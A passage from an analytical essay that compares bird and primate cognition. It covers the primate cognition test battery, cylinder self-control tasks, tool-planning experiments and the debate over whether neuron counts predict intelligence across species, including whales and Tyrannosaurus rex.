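Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for ravens, leaving out the task in which an animal uses a stick to rake in food. They took eight chicks from captive parents when the chicks were three weeks old, and the two experimenters raised them by hand with the help of volunteers. The birds chose by pointing or pecking with their beaks through a wire mesh. They did the tasks at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, except for one bird that stopped taking part during the second round.

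They compared the ravens' scores with those of Herrmann's apes, a much larger sample of 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Their statistical model estimates the odds of a correct choice, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On the model's logarithmic scale, chimpanzees led ravens by 0.374 in causality and by 1.139 more than that, or 1.513, in space. Since e^1.513 is about 4.5, a chimpanzee's odds of finding the food in the space tasks were 4.5 times a raven's. If a raven was right half the time, a chimpanzee would be right 82 percent of the time. The table repeats this calculation for the other scales.

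| Scale | Chimpanzee odds ÷ raven odds | Orangutan odds ÷ raven odds |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Theory of mind | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Causality | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Communication | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Space | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Pika and colleagues describe the ravens as similar to the apes on quantities and theory of mind, slightly below them on causality and communication, and lower on space. Their title, which states that ravens "parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills", is a generous summary, since the apes were ahead in all ten comparisons. Most of these leads are too small to be sure of with eight ravens, but a sample that small can't establish equality either. In causality, the confidence interval for the chimpanzees' odds runs from 0.9 to 2.5 times the ravens', which is consistent with anything from a tie to a substantial lead.

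The paper also calls the interaction between species and scale significant, although its P value of 0.059 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. An interaction would mean that the size of the apes' lead depends on the scale. Without one, the simplest summary would be that apes did somewhat better across the whole battery.

The model leaves out three social tasks for which the rate of success by guessing is unknown. The team analysed these separately and found no significant difference between the species. The ravens' estimated scores were higher than the apes' for following a person's gaze and drawing a person's attention to food, but lower for copying a demonstrated solution.

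The ravens' scores did not change significantly with age, and Pika and colleagues conclude that their "full-blown cognitive skills" were present at four months. Ravens do develop quickly, but the study's design makes this result hard to interpret. One experimenter ran most of the tests at 4 and 8 months, and the other ran most of them at 12 and 16 months. If the birds did worse with the second experimenter, this could have hidden an improvement with age. Pika and colleagues tried to separate the effects of age and experimenter, but they had little data for this because the experimenter changed only once. The birds' responses to the two experimenters also varied considerably between individuals and tasks.

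Ravens' low scores on the spatial tasks are odd, because ravens hide food and steal from one another's stores, and other experiments have shown that they can track hidden objects. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. They also caution that eight ravens can't represent their species, and that the same score can come from different mental processes. They state that they are not claiming ravens and great apes have generally similar abilities.

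### Parrots, monkeys and lemurs on the same battery

Parrots did much worse in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots* (Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues, 2019), where African grey parrots and three species of macaw scored at chance on all the scales. Yet they were significantly worse than previously tested primates on only one scale. Chimpanzees beat them in the physical tasks but not in the social ones.

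A tie between parrots and primates on this battery is weak evidence of equal ability if the parrots may only have been guessing. Most of the tasks offer two or three choices, so guessing still earns food half or a third of the time. *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) suggests that the parrots may have settled for guessing. It cites an experiment in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys remembered the location of food better with nine choices than with two, perhaps because a guess among nine was much less likely to succeed.

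Testing conditions also differed between the parrots and the ravens. Pika and colleagues point out that the parrots worked with ten familiar experimenters, none of whom had hand-raised them, and four unfamiliar assistants. This might explain part of the difference between the two groups' scores. If so, scores depend partly on an animal's relationship with the tester, which makes birds even harder to compare with apes.

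An African grey parrot named Griffin did far better on a different test. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2018) describes his experiments on the disjunctive syllogism, the inference that if food is in A or B and it isn't in A, it must be in B. Griffin did better on these and related tasks than great apes or preschool children. He is a single bird with long experience of experiments, so his results can't establish what grey parrots in general can do. But they show that chance scores on the battery don't mean a parrot's brain is incapable of reasoning about hidden food.

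Tests on monkeys show the same weakness in the battery. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. A chimpanzee's brain is nearly six times as large as a long-tailed macaque's, and the macaques were on average less than three years old. Yet chimpanzees beat them only on space and causality, and the difference in causality disappeared without the stick task, which no monkey solved.

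The macaques did significantly better than both ape species on the theory of mind tests, but Schmitt and colleagues don't conclude that macaques understand minds better than chimpanzees do. The animals could solve one task by choosing the cup nearest to the person's hand, and following someone's gaze may be little more than a reflex.

Fichtel and colleagues extended the comparison to three species of lemur. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses for lemurs and monkeys. An animal guessing at random would score 33 percent on the space tests and 50 percent on the quantity tests. The causality scores include the stick task, which only one of these animals solved.

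| Animal | Brain volume (cm³) | Space | Quantities | Causality | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey mouse lemur | 1.6 | 51 | 64 | 44 | 52 |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 22.9 | 44 | 59 | 49 | 50 |
| Ruffed lemur | 32.1 | 47 | 66 | 51 | 53 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 64 | 54 | 67 | 46 | 53 |
| Olive baboon | 167.4 | 69 | 66 | 46 | 69 |

A baboon's brain is about 100 times the size of a mouse lemur's, but baboons scored only two percentage points higher on quantities. Chimpanzees did not differ significantly from mouse lemurs on quantities, communication or theory of mind. On space, chimpanzees beat every species except baboons. Brain size doesn't fully explain that lead, because chimpanzees also beat orangutans, whose brains are slightly larger. But the space scale separates apes from smaller-brained primates most clearly, and it is also where ravens were furthest behind the apes. Ravens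 came close to apes largely on the same scales as lemurs did.

This weakens the battery's support for line 1. If a mouse lemur can match a chimpanzee at choosing the larger pile of food, a raven that also does so hasn't shown ape-like intelligence. Fichtel and colleagues note that some fish and insects have similar basic number skills. The lemurs may be smarter than people have assumed, but the battery can't show this if most animals can do its easier tasks.

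The battery also took its structure from human psychology. Discover Wildlife's *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* reports on a study of individual differences among great apes, whose abilities did not cluster as human results would suggest. Bohn, one of the researchers, says nobody has built tools specifically to assess the different aspects of ape cognition. Pika and colleagues cite a similar result from a reanalysis of the original chimpanzee and child data, which found a distinct spatial ability but did not support the division into physical and social abilities.

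### Reaching round a transparent tube

The cylinder task is much simpler. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube open at both ends. Once it has done this correctly in at least four out of five trials, the experimenter replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food and has to resist reaching straight for it. It passes a trial if it goes to one of the open ends without first bumping into the wall. Its score is usually the percentage of ten trials it passes.

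Evan MacLean and colleagues made the cylinder task a standard comparison in *The evolution of self-control* (2014). They tested 567 animals from 36 species, including 23 primate and seven bird species, on the cylinder task, a second task called A-not-B, or both. Species with larger brains tended to do better, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain size relative to body size. Great apes had the highest scores.

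The birds in that study included two species of jay but no crows. In 2016 Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows. The ravens passed every trial, as chimpanzees had. The jackdaws averaged 97 percent and the New Caledonian crows 92 percent. The jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, although a jackdaw's brain has a volume of 5.2 cubic centimetres and a gorilla's has a volume of 490.

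Kabadayi and colleagues left out the A-not-B task because they doubted that it measures self-control. In this task, an animal repeatedly finds food in container A, then watches the experimenter move it to container B, and fails if it searches A again. MacLean's team gave each animal only one such trial. They also included a third container that never held food. As Kabadayi and colleagues understood it, the team counted a search there as a failure of self-control, even though the animal had no habit of searching that container and so had no such habit to resist. New Caledonian crows did better on a similar task after training to follow human hand movements, so failures may come from losing track of the food.

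How birds compare with primates depends on the task. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the A-not-B results and finds that only monkeys and apes scored above chance. The birds did not, but the analysis covers only a few bird species and none from the crow genus, so it can't show how ravens would do.

The term "self-control" is also disputed. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, praises the size of MacLean's study but argues that it doesn't provide insight into how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a better one later. An animal that reaches for the wall of a tube gains nothing, so the task tests only whether it can hold back a useless movement. Kabadayi and colleagues agree, and call the ability motor self-regulation.

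Ravens and chimpanzees also reached the highest possible score, which makes the comparison less informative. The five ravens' perfect score shows that they can do the task reliably, but the two species may still differ greatly on a harder one.

### Parrots, cats and the size of the tube

If neuron numbers determine success on the task, large parrots should pass it too, because they have about as many neurons in the pallium as crows do. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) tested 38 parrots from the four species that had taken the primate battery. The parrots passed 45 percent of trials on average, compared with 96 percent for the crow species. The table compares the parrots with other animals, though several of the scores come from small samples.

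| Animal | Average score (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Cat, large glass tube | 98.8 | – |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95 | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 | 89 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7 | 2.9 |
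| Cat, small plastic tube | 73.8 | – |
| Great green macaw | 59 | – |
| Blue-throated macaw | 51 | – |
| African grey parrot | 34 | – |
| Blue-headed macaw | 33 | – |

Several of the parrots' failures had little to do with self-control. Under the standard rules, a bird fails if it touches the tube at all before reaching the food. When the researchers counted only touches directed towards the food, the great green macaws' score rose from 59 to 77 percent and the blue-throated macaws' from 51 to 67 percent. The other touches may have come from curiosity or boredom. The grey parrots and blue-headed macaws barely improved, so most of their errors seem to have been attempts to reach the food through the wall. All the birds in both species were only about a year old, and their self-control may not have finished developing.

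The parrots also learned during the test. The great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial, and all their later failures were touches away from the food. A ten-trial average therefore reflects both self-control and speed of learning. Kabadayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing serotonin in marmosets' prefrontal cortex disrupted their detours around a barrier while they were learning the task, but not afterwards. An animal that has learned the detour may no longer need self-control to make it.

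Experience with transparent objects also matters. Kabadayi, Jacobs and Osvath (2017), in *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens*, tested four raven chicks every week from their sixth week. The chicks passed all ten trials with the opaque tube at seven or eight weeks of age, but did not do so with the transparent tube until nine or ten weeks. A fifth chick, which had never encountered a transparent object, was first tested at ten weeks. It immediately passed every trial with the opaque tube and with a wire mesh that only partly hid the food. With the transparent tube, it passed three of ten trials in its first week of testing, five in its second and all ten in its third.

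This was only one chick, but its scores show how much performance on the task can change in two weeks. An experimenter who tested it only once would have ranked a raven below a grey parrot. The adult ravens tested in 2016 had experience with transparent surfaces from a young age. Lack of such experience is less likely to explain the parrots' low scores, because they had spent two months working with people through a transparent panel during the primate battery.

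Cats provided the clearest evidence that the apparatus matters. In *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018) tested the same eight pet cats with four tubes. The large tubes were 18.5 centimetres wide, so a cat could put its head in, while the small ones were 9.5 centimetres wide, so it had to use a paw. The cats passed 98.75 percent of trials with the large glass tube and 97.5 percent with the large plastic one, but 83.75 percent with the small glass tube and 73.75 percent with the small plastic one.

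Cats would rank above bonobos, gorillas and jackdaws if tested with the large glass tube, but below rhesus macaques, dogs and scrub jays if tested with the small plastic one. Tiredness doesn't explain the difference, because the cats did the large plastic tube last and were nearly perfect.

Bobrowicz and Osvath then tested the effects of the tube's dimensions separately in seven of the cats. The cats went round a transparent barrier in 47 to 63 percent of trials when the food was directly behind it, and in 96 to 97 percent when the food was 4.5 centimetres behind it. In another experiment, they passed at least 97 percent of trials with wide openings but 84 to 87 percent with narrow ones. The length of the barrier had no significant effect. Food close to the barrier probably tempts a cat to reach straight for it, and a narrow opening requires more precise movement.

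These results may also apply to the parrots. The grey parrots and blue-headed macaws, which had the lowest scores, used tubes 5 centimetres wide, while the blue-throated and great green macaws used tubes 9 and 11 centimetres wide. The researchers had matched the tubes to the birds' size, so a narrow tube wasn't necessarily harder for a small parrot to enter, but the food was closer to the tube's wall. Age, species and tube size varied together, so the effect of each can't be separated in these data. Testing the same parrots with several tubes would show how much tube size mattered.

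The cylinder task doesn't predict well how parrots handle delayed rewards either. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes an experiment in which Griffin, a grey parrot, chose between two cups of tokens, each token worth a piece of nut. One cup was within reach, and the other held one more token but was available only after a wait. Griffin chose to wait in most trials, sometimes for up to 15 minutes. In a different test, where food piled up in front of the bird until it started eating, grey parrots waited only two or three seconds. A species can therefore look patient or impulsive depending on how the experimenter presents the reward.

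*High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports that a small songbird also does well on the cylinder task. Success doesn't seem to require a large brain or the wide range of abilities known in apes and crows. *Bird brains* (2016) cautions against treating a single measure of self-regulation as a proxy for cognition and recommends looking for consistent results across several different tasks. Different tasks often give consistent results for crows, but not for parrots.

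Uneven performance across cognitive tests may be normal. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows as species that excel in one area yet do poorly in others that researchers expected to go with it. On this view, no single score can rank a crow and a chimpanzee by intelligence. Line 1 would then have to specify an ability, and any conclusion about computation would apply only to that ability.

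### Ravens that pick a tool for later

Planning is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a puzzle box by dropping a stone into it. Later they showed the birds the box without a stone, then took the box away. Each raven could then choose one object, in a different place, from a tray that held the stone and several useless items. The researchers brought the box back 15 minutes later. In a second version, the useful object was a token that the raven could later exchange with a person for food.

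The ravens took the useful object in roughly four out of five trials, and they also succeeded when they had to wait 17 hours to use it. They often passed up a small piece of food on the tray for an object that would get them better food later. In a 2006 experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, bonobos and orangutans had also saved tools for later. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan as flexibly as apes.

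Johan Lind tested a simpler explanation in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). Lind simulated an animal that never imagines the future. It only learns which behaviours and which situations tend to lead to something good. After each step, it updates two numbers:

Δv = a × (u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = b × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is how strongly the animal tends to respond to a situation with a particular behaviour, and w is the value it has learned to attach to the situation. The next situation has an inborn value u′, which is high for food, and a learned value w′. The constants a and b set how fast the animal learns. The animal usually chooses the behaviour with the highest v, but sometimes tries others.

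Suppose food is worth 10, b is 0.1, and having the stone beside the box starts with no value. The first time the animal drops the stone in and gets food, the value of having the stone there rises to 1. The second time it rises to 1.9, and after twenty times it is about 8.8. Since this situation is now valuable in itself, it rewards whatever came before it, such as picking up the stone. Eventually the animal takes a stone whenever it sees one, without needing to think about the box, because stones have become valuable to it.

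Lind used this model to simulate the training and tests from both the raven and ape experiments, and its choices followed the main patterns in the animals' results. Lind concluded that associative learning might fully explain both experiments. If it does, ravens would still match apes, but their success would reveal little about how much computation planning takes, because animals could pass the tests without planning.

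The model also shows that the choice itself may need little computation, since the model stores a small table of values and updates it with a few additions and multiplications. But Lind's simulated animal starts with the stone, the box and the food already identified. A real raven has to recognise them by sight and control its beak and body, which may take far more computation than deciding which object to pick.

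Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf had already objected in 2017 that the ravens could have learned the value of the stone and the token in training. Osvath and Kabadayi defended their interpretation in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). One result in their favour is that the ravens' choices depended on how soon they could use the object, which wouldn't happen if they simply took stones whenever they could. But associative learning can also be sensitive to delays, so this result doesn't rule out Lind's explanation.

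A stronger test gives the animal several tools that have all been useful before. Markus Boeckle and colleagues used such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). The crows saw one of two devices that held food, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They picked the tool that fitted the device they had seen, and ignored a less attractive piece of food and other tools that had worked in the past.

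A general liking for useful objects can't explain these choices, which makes the simplest associative account less plausible. The crows must have remembered which device they saw and matched a tool to it. But they might have learned that a certain device goes with a certain tool, without imagining themselves using the tool, so the experiment doesn't show how far ahead a crow can think.

### Language, culture and long chains of reasoning

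None of these tests requires language. The battery's communication scale tests whether an animal can use a glance or a pointing finger as a cue, or can get a person to notice food. African grey parrots have done more than this in other studies. One of them, Griffin, used tokens to represent numbers of nuts. But no test taken by both birds and apes measures whether they can combine words into new sentences or learn from a written explanation.

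The battery also doesn't test cumulative culture, the process by which each generation inherits knowledge, improves it and passes it on. Its closest test is whether an animal copies one demonstration of how to open a tube. Only one of the monkeys tested by Schmitt and colleagues used the demonstrated technique, and only once. Lemurs never did. Clumsy hands and a human demonstrator may partly explain these results, since wild long-tailed macaques have local traditions of handling stones. Yet even a perfect score would show only that an animal can copy a method, not that its species can build on one over generations. Herrmann and colleagues attributed the children's lead in the social tasks to special skills for taking part in a culture.

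The tests also involve only short chains of steps. In the hardest spatial tasks, an animal has to follow two swaps among three cups. In the planning experiments, it has to choose an object, keep it and use it. Writing a long program or proving a theorem can take hundreds of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones. Over that many steps, small differences in reliability matter a great deal. Suppose one animal gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent. On a test of ten separate one-step trials, the first would get a perfect score about 90 percent of the time and the second about 60 percent, so a small study could easily find no difference between them. On a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row, the first would succeed about 37 percent of the time and the second less than 1 percent.

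## How well neuron counts predict cognition across species

Neuron counts may be enough to explain why crows are clever. But if animals with the same number of neurons differ widely in ability, something else matters too, and better algorithms are one candidate.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel is the main advocate of the neuron-count hypothesis, which holds that cognitive ability depends on the absolute number of neurons, regardless of brain or body size. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), an early statement of the hypothesis, describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. At first the hypothesis covered neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. That version would rank African elephants above humans, because Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found a vast number of neurons in the elephant cerebellum (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). More recent versions focus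 on the pallium, where humans have more neurons than elephants. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of pallial neurons the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive capacity across vertebrates.

The elephant also gave the hypothesis some support. In MacLean's 2014 study of self-control, the Asian elephant did poorly despite its huge brain. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants may have too few prefrontal neurons for decisions that require self-control. But she proposed this explanation after the result was known, and the elephant had already helped shape the hypothesis, so a fair test needs other animals.

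### Feeding innovations in wild birds

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*. They assembled neuron counts for 240 birds of 111 species, all made by dissolving the brain. They measured intelligence by feeding innovations, which are sightings of a wild bird eating a new food or using a new technique to get food. Their database holds more than 4,400 such reports, published in 204 ornithology journals between 1960 and 2020. They excluded owls because few people see their behaviour at night, which left 99 species.

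People report more innovations in birds they watch more. The statistical model therefore adjusted for the number of papers published on each species, the size of its range, and whether it migrates, lives in towns, or lives on islands. It also accounted for how closely the species are related.

Bird species with more neurons had more reported innovations, especially new techniques. Neuron counts in the pallium, and to a lesser extent the cerebellum, predicted innovation better than counts in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition. The relationship remained after the team adjusted for body mass. Species with more densely packed neurons had fewer reported innovations, because the most innovative birds tend to have larger brains, and larger bird brains are less densely packed. These results provide no evidence that dense packing in itself makes a bird cleverer.

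The size of the effect is harder to judge because the main text shows fitted curves but not how much of the variation in innovation neuron count explains. The data also make it hard to separate the effect of neuron count from that of brain size. In a second model, a bird's absolute and relative brain size together accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in pallial neurons, so brain size alone might have predicted innovation almost as well as neuron count.

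Innovation is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's finches* attributes differences in innovation between closely related finches to how long they keep trying, and more persistent birds are not necessarily more intelligent. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reports innovation in the group that includes ostriches and emus, which are not known for their intelligence. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 species that people had introduced outside their native range. The coefficients were between −0.09 and 0, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. However, these correlations don't account for relatedness between species, and they use brain size instead of neuron counts.

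### Two monkeys and two parrots

Sol Rueda and colleagues compared birds only with other birds, but AI Impacts paired birds with primates that have similar numbers of neurons in the whole brain. One pair was the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw. The other, with about half as many neurons, was the owl monkey (1.5 billion) and the grey parrot (1.6 billion). If the number of neurons matters and the layout of the brain doesn't, the pair with more neurons should do better than the other pair, and the bird in each pair should do as well as the primate.

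Tegan McCaslin, who ran the project, collected published observations of each animal and its close relatives in the wild and summarised them, concealing as far as possible whether the animal was a bird or a primate. A pilot survey covering eight kinds of behaviour went to 12 online workers and a panel of six that included McCaslin. A shorter survey covering four kinds went to 104 online workers, and the analysis included only the 77 who had understood the instructions. They rated the "cognitive complexity" of each animal's behaviour and how much each kind of behaviour reveals about intelligence.

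When AI Impacts weighted the ratings by importance, the larger-brained animals scored higher, with no clear difference between birds and primates. The panel mostly agreed, placing the squirrel monkey first, the macaw close behind and the owl monkey last. The table gives the differences in the average ratings given by the 77 workers. A positive number means the first animal scored higher.

| Behaviour | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot |
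|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 | – |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Social life | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Care of young | – | −0.4 | 0.1 | – |

The advantage of the larger brains comes almost entirely from tool use. In the other categories, none of the five differences between a larger-brained animal and its smaller-brained relative is statistically significant, and in three of them the smaller-brained animal did better. Birds and primates also tie only on average. The monkeys did better on navigation and the parrots on social life, though one of the two social differences falls just short of significance.

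The tool-use ratings are seriously flawed because they equate a lack of reports with a lack of tool use. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, yet captive grey parrots do use them. Both species are wary of unfamiliar objects, and fewer people have studied them in the wild than have studied squirrel monkeys. A few good field reports could have removed most of the effect of brain size. Since the macaw probably also has more pallial neurons than the squirrel monkey, the survey is weak evidence for the hypothesis, as AI Impacts largely concedes.

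### Whales, giraffes and fish

Whales used to be the most obvious counterexample. Researchers who counted neurons in thin slices of cortex estimated 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale. The pilot whale figure is over twice the human count, but nothing in pilot whales' behaviour suggests that they outthink people, so either the estimate or the hypothesis had to be wrong.

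Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' much lower count for the minke whale, 3.2 billion, is close to what they expected from a rule for whales and hoofed mammals,

N = e^17.052 × M^0.6,

where N is the number of cortical neurons and M is brain mass in grams. For a short-finned pilot whale, with a brain of 2,818 grams, the rule gives 3.0 billion neurons, about a twelfth of the older estimate. Whales would then fall between monkeys and great apes. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues add that there is no solid behavioural evidence that whales match apes. The new count persuaded some critics of the hypothesis. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, withdrew their earlier argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being smarter.

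The pilot whale's 3 billion neurons are still a prediction, not a count. Minke whales filter their food from the water, while pilot whales are toothed whales, which generally have much larger brains for their body size. Primates depart from the rule that most other mammals follow, and toothed whales might too. Undersampling may also not fully explain the high estimates, since too small a sample makes an estimate erratic but doesn't by itself push it upwards.

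Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also doubt that a whale neuron is equal to a primate neuron. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches than those of giraffes and fewer of the spines that receive signals. All of the whale neurons contain a protein that helps cells produce heat, compared with about 35 percent of cortical neurons in hoofed mammals. A whale might therefore do less with 3 billion neurons than a primate would. This is plausible, but it weakens the hypothesis, because if equal counts imply equal ability only when the neurons are alike, we can't predict from counts alone how a crow should compare with a chimpanzee.

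The giraffe would be a good test of how well neuron counts predict cognition. It has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons, as many as a rhesus macaque and more than the 1.2 billion estimated for a raven's pallium. If giraffes did much worse than macaques and ravens on tests suited to their bodies, their neurons would have to be less capable or their wiring less useful.

Small-brained fish are a different kind of counterexample. Caspar and colleagues cite studies in which fish showed various abilities comparable to those of large-brained animals, including primates. Barton and Barrett (2025) write in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that some fish can use their reflections to guide behaviour directed at their own bodies, which psychologists have often treated as a sign of self-recognition. These results show that animals can pass some supposedly advanced tests without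 a large brain, but not that fish match primates in general, just as a mouse lemur's success with quantities doesn't show that it matches a chimpanzee.

Sol Rueda and colleagues cite a comparison of apes, corvids and pigeons in five areas, including short-term memory, number and self-recognition. Apes and corvids did equally well in all five, and pigeons matched them in three. Neuron counts were a poor predictor of the level a species could reach, but a better predictor of how fast the animals learned and how flexibly they applied a rule to new situations. If that is right, tests that record only whether an animal eventually succeeds will miss much of what extra neurons provide.

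### Neurons and body size

Larger animals generally have more neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues find that in mammals other than primates, the number of cortical neurons scales with body mass to the power of 0.455, so an animal with ten times the body mass has about 2.9 times as many. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass accounts for 78 to 82 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals, about 90 percent across primates, 60 percent across all birds, and 88 percent across parrots and songbirds. Even humans and ravens have about as many neurons as their body size predicts within their own groups.

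Caspar and colleagues infer that many forebrain neurons may serve demands that grow with body size, such as processing more sensation and controlling more movement. Neuron counts could then correlate with cognitive ability partly because large animals differ from small ones in other ways. For example, they tend to live longer and have more time to learn.

Body size can't explain everything, because its relationship to neuron count differs between groups. A raven weighs far less than an ostrich but has many more pallial neurons. Sol Rueda and colleagues also found that neuron counts predicted innovation after they adjusted for body mass, so body size is unlikely to be the whole explanation in birds. Nobody has done a comparable analysis that covers both birds and primates.

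Comparisons within a species avoid some of these problems, since the animals share a body plan and a type of brain. Caspar and colleagues report mixed results. Studies of guppies bred for larger brains support a link between neuron number and cognition, but studies of laboratory mice do not. In humans, indirect measures of neuron number are moderately related to cognitive performance, and the relationship differs markedly between men and women.

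### The dispute over Tyrannosaurus rex

An extinct animal provides an unusual test of how far neuron counts can be trusted. In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2023), Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron counts for theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes *Tyrannosaurus rex* and gave rise to birds. The telencephalon consists of the pallium and the structures just beneath it. The method has five steps:

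1. Scan a fossil skull to measure the cavity that held the brain.
2. Convert that volume to a brain mass.
3. Compare the brain and body mass with those of living birds and reptiles, to decide which group the dinosaur most resembled.
4. Calculate the number of neurons from the relationship between brain mass and neurons in that group.
5. Infer the dinosaur's abilities from living animals with similar counts.

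Herculano-Houzel concluded that theropods resembled early branches of the bird family tree, so she used bird neuron densities to estimate their neuron counts. According to Tetrapod Zoology's *T. rex the Tool Maker*, her estimate for *T. rex* was more than 2 billion neurons. That is more than any crow has in its pallium, and between the cortical counts of a macaque and a baboon. She inferred that *T. rex* thought somewhat like those monkeys and suggested that it might have used tools.

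*How smart was T. rex?* (Caspar and colleagues, 2024) challenged both the neuron count and what Herculano-Houzel inferred from it. The count depends on how much of the skull cavity the brain filled and how densely its neurons were packed. According to Sciworthy, the original data were based on the assumption that theropod brains filled the cavity completely, whereas a crocodile's brain leaves much of it empty. Reptiles also have far fewer neurons per unit of brain volume than birds, and theropods are related to both (Science News Explores, *Just how brainy was a T. rex?*). To use invented figures, if a full cavity and bird-like density give 2 billion neurons, then a brain that filled half the cavity at a tenth of that density would have 100 million.

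Jensen and colleagues joined the dispute in 2025 with a critique of Caspar's team. According to Caspar and colleagues, Jensen's team starts from the idea that warm-blooded animals need more food and evolved larger, denser brains to find it. Such brains would let them explore possibilities mentally before acting. *T. rex* was probably warm-blooded, so on this view it should have shared some of these features with birds and mammals. Jensen and colleagues also called the number of neurons in the telencephalon the "best available brain-based proxy" for cognitive performance in living birds and mammals.

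Caspar and colleagues replied in December 2025 that the fossils don't show warm blood and large brains evolving together. Theropods seem to have been warm-blooded from early on, but one branch, the ceratosaurs, kept small brains with an ancestral shape for about 150 million years. They also objected that none of the 16 articles cited as evidence for a close link between neuron counts and cognition had examined neuron counts directly. Most had used the size of the brain or its parts, often relative to body size.

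The two teams agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both hold that nobody can reliably infer a dinosaur's neuron density from its relative brain size or say how much of the skull its brain filled, so both conclude that the resulting neuron counts are too uncertain to support claims about dinosaur intelligence. They disagree about how useful neuron counts are for living animals, and on that question Jensen and colleagues are closer to Herculano-Houzel.

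Researchers can count a crow's neurons directly, so the first four steps of the dinosaur method cause no difficulty for crows. They still face the fifth step, inferring cognitive ability from the neuron count. Even if *T. rex* had exactly as many neurons as a baboon, it would not necessarily have thought like one, and the same doubt applies to inferring from a macaw's neuron count that it has a macaque's abilities.

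### Relatives, noise and the choice of test

Species are not independent data points, because related species can inherit the same traits from a common ancestor. Suppose a researcher compares 20 species of crow with 20 species of pigeon and finds that all the crows have more neurons and innovate more. If each family inherited its neuron count and habits from one ancestor, the 40 species provide only one independent comparison. Even if the two traits were unrelated, the family with more neurons would have had a 50% chance of also being the more innovative one. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation is concentrated in a few separate lineages, so even a large sample may contain few independent cases.

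Statistical models can correct for relatedness if researchers know the family tree. Herculano-Houzel found that scores on the cylinder task rise with the number of pallial neurons across primates and birds, but Sol Rueda and colleagues point out that this analysis did not rule out shared ancestry as the cause of the correlation. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that combines measured neuron counts with a correction for relatedness. That study, by Sol Rueda and colleagues, covers one kind of behaviour in one class of animals.

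Noisy measurements have the opposite effect and can hide a real relationship. If r is the true correlation between neurons and ability, the correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

r × √(a × b),

where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. With invented figures, a true correlation of 0.8, neuron counts with a reliability of 0.9 and a behavioural test with a reliability of 0.5 would give an observed correlation of about 0.54. A weak result may therefore reflect a poor test and not a weak link. The same problem makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, since its defenders can blame almost any failure on the measurements.

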